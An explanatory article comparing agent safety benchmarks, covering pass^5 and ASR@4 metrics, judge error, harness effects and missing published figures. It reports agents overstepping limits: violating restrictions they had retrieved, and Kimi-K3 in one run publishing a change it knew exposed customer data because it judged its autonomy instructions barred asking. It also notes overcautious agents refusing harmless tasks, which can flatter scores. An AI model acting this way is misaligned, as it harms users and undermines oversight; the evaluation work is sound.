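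The benchmark has 110 tasks in nine simulated workplaces, and each agent attempts every task five times. An attempt is safe if the agent takes no harmful action, even if it stops to ask the user for a decision. The main measure, safety pass^5, is the share of tasks on which all five attempts are safe. Li and colleagues adapted it from τ-bench's pass^k by requiring each attempt to avoid a violation instead of requiring it to succeed.

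GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. If one safe attempt out of five were enough, Gemini would score 46.4% and DeepSeek 51.8%, putting DeepSeek ahead.

The reversal comes from the number of mixed tasks, meaning those with both safe and unsafe attempts. Gemini had 25 and DeepSeek had 47. The paper does not give the mean, but these counts limit it to between 28.2% and 41.8% for Gemini and between 17.6% and 43.3% for DeepSeek, so it is unclear which model is safer on a single attempt.

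GPT-6 Astra committed at least one violation on 27.3% of tasks, but its violation rate per attempt could be anywhere from 5.5% to 27.3%. A company deciding whether to let the agent handle its calendar would need the rate per attempt to predict how many entries will reveal something private.

The choice of tasks lowered the scores. Li and colleagues included each of the first 63 tasks only if GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely on it in two out of three trial runs, and the 47 tasks they generated from these also had to make the model act unsafely consistently. The results therefore describe difficult cases, not typical office work.

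GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. If false alarms occur independently, a judge that wrongly flagged 10% of safe attempts would give a perfectly safe agent a score of only 59% over five attempts. Astra scored 72.7%, so the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than about 6%. Judge error could still explain some of Astra's failures.

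In half of the tasks that Astra failed, the run that the researchers examined showed that it had retrieved the relevant restriction and then violated it. When the request did not conflict with a safety rule, Astra was safe in every run on 96.4% of file tasks but only 65.6% of communication tasks. As with Larsen's copyright prompts, the mix of tasks can change the overall strict rate even if the model stays the same.

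### A benchmark that separates safety from incompetence

An agent can pass a strict safety test because it is too weak to complete the harmful action. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents, which edit files and run programs, by pairing each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that requires similar work. For example, a risky task might ask the agent to merge code despite a failed safety check, while in its twin all the checks pass.

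Each agent attempts the risky task and its twin four times each. A risky task is eligible only if the agent completes the twin on all four attempts. An eligible task counts as a failure if any of the four risky attempts causes harm. ASR@4 is the share of eligible tasks that fail, so 100% minus ASR@4 is the share with no harm in four attempts. Software checks for the harm itself, such as a secret arriving at an outside server. The benchmark therefore measures consequences, which Halloran's counts of refusals by tool-using models could not measure.

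The researchers tested 11 models with up to five harnesses. A harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR@4 for five of the stronger models.

| Model | Lowest ASR@4 | Harness | Highest ASR@4 | Harness |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% | Pi | 33.3% | Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | Claude Code | 28.7% | Mini-SWE-agent |
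| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | Mini-SWE-agent | 77.0% | Codex |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% | OpenCode | 43.6% | Codex |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% | OpenCode | 63.6% | Codex |

Changing the harness changed GLM-5.3's result by almost 49 percentage points. The model completed the harmless twins of 96.2% of tasks with both harnesses, so a difference in competence doesn't explain the change. A model's strict rate is hard to interpret without the name of the harness.

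Feng, Xiong and colleagues traced some failures to instructions in the harness. On one mixed task, Kimi-K3 interpreted the same Codex instructions differently in two runs, although it noticed both times that a change would expose customers' data. In one run, it considered pausing but decided that its instructions to work independently left no room to ask, and published the change. In the other, it concluded that the instructions did not override safety and stopped.

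Newer models did better, and the improvement was much larger in Claude Code than in Codex. In Claude Code, ASR@4 fell from 52.8% for Opus 4.6 to 20.9% for Opus 4.8. In Codex, it fell from 70.4% for GPT-5.5 to 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 20.9% rate for Opus 4.8 could mean that anywhere from 5.2% of attempts were harmful, if each failed task had one harmful attempt, to 20.9%, if every attempt at those tasks was harmful. The researchers also turned off protections that many users would have. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, which normally limits what a program can reach. The rates therefore probably overstate the risk for someone who leaves these protections on.

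Requiring four successes on the harmless twin also has a drawback. It excludes tasks the agent completes only some of the time and tasks whose harmless version it refuses, so an overcautious agent could have a low ASR@4 based on fewer tasks. Feng, Xiong and colleagues publish the share of twins completed beside each rate so that readers can notice this.

### What the published figures leave out

None of these results include a majority rate. This omission matters less than the missing strict rates for plain harmful requests, because one harmful action can do the damage even if most attempts are safe. But the browser results show that a majority rate could easily have given a perfect score to a model with nine broken scenarios.

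BARC-Bench uses five attempts, V³AST-Bench uses four, and Anthropic's agent tests use 10, 15 or 200, so their strict rates are not comparable.

Some developers respond to high averages by replacing the prompts. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its older set of harmful requests as too saturated to show incremental changes. It planned to replace that set in its reports with a harder set of longer conversations, which it had introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent. Harder prompts can reveal new weaknesses, but they also make results harder to compare with those from earlier models. Repeated sampling of the old set could also separate models with similar averages, because a small difference in the mean can become a large one in the strict rate.

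The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November, less than four months after the Opus 5 card. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone reporting a refusal rate for either one needs to state whether those safeguards were on.

Most of the missing information would take little space to publish. For the Claude Code test, Anthropic would need to report only 61 numbers per model, one count of refusals for each malicious prompt. Readers could then calculate the strict, majority and mean refusal rates, and estimate the strict rate for any number of attempts up to ten.
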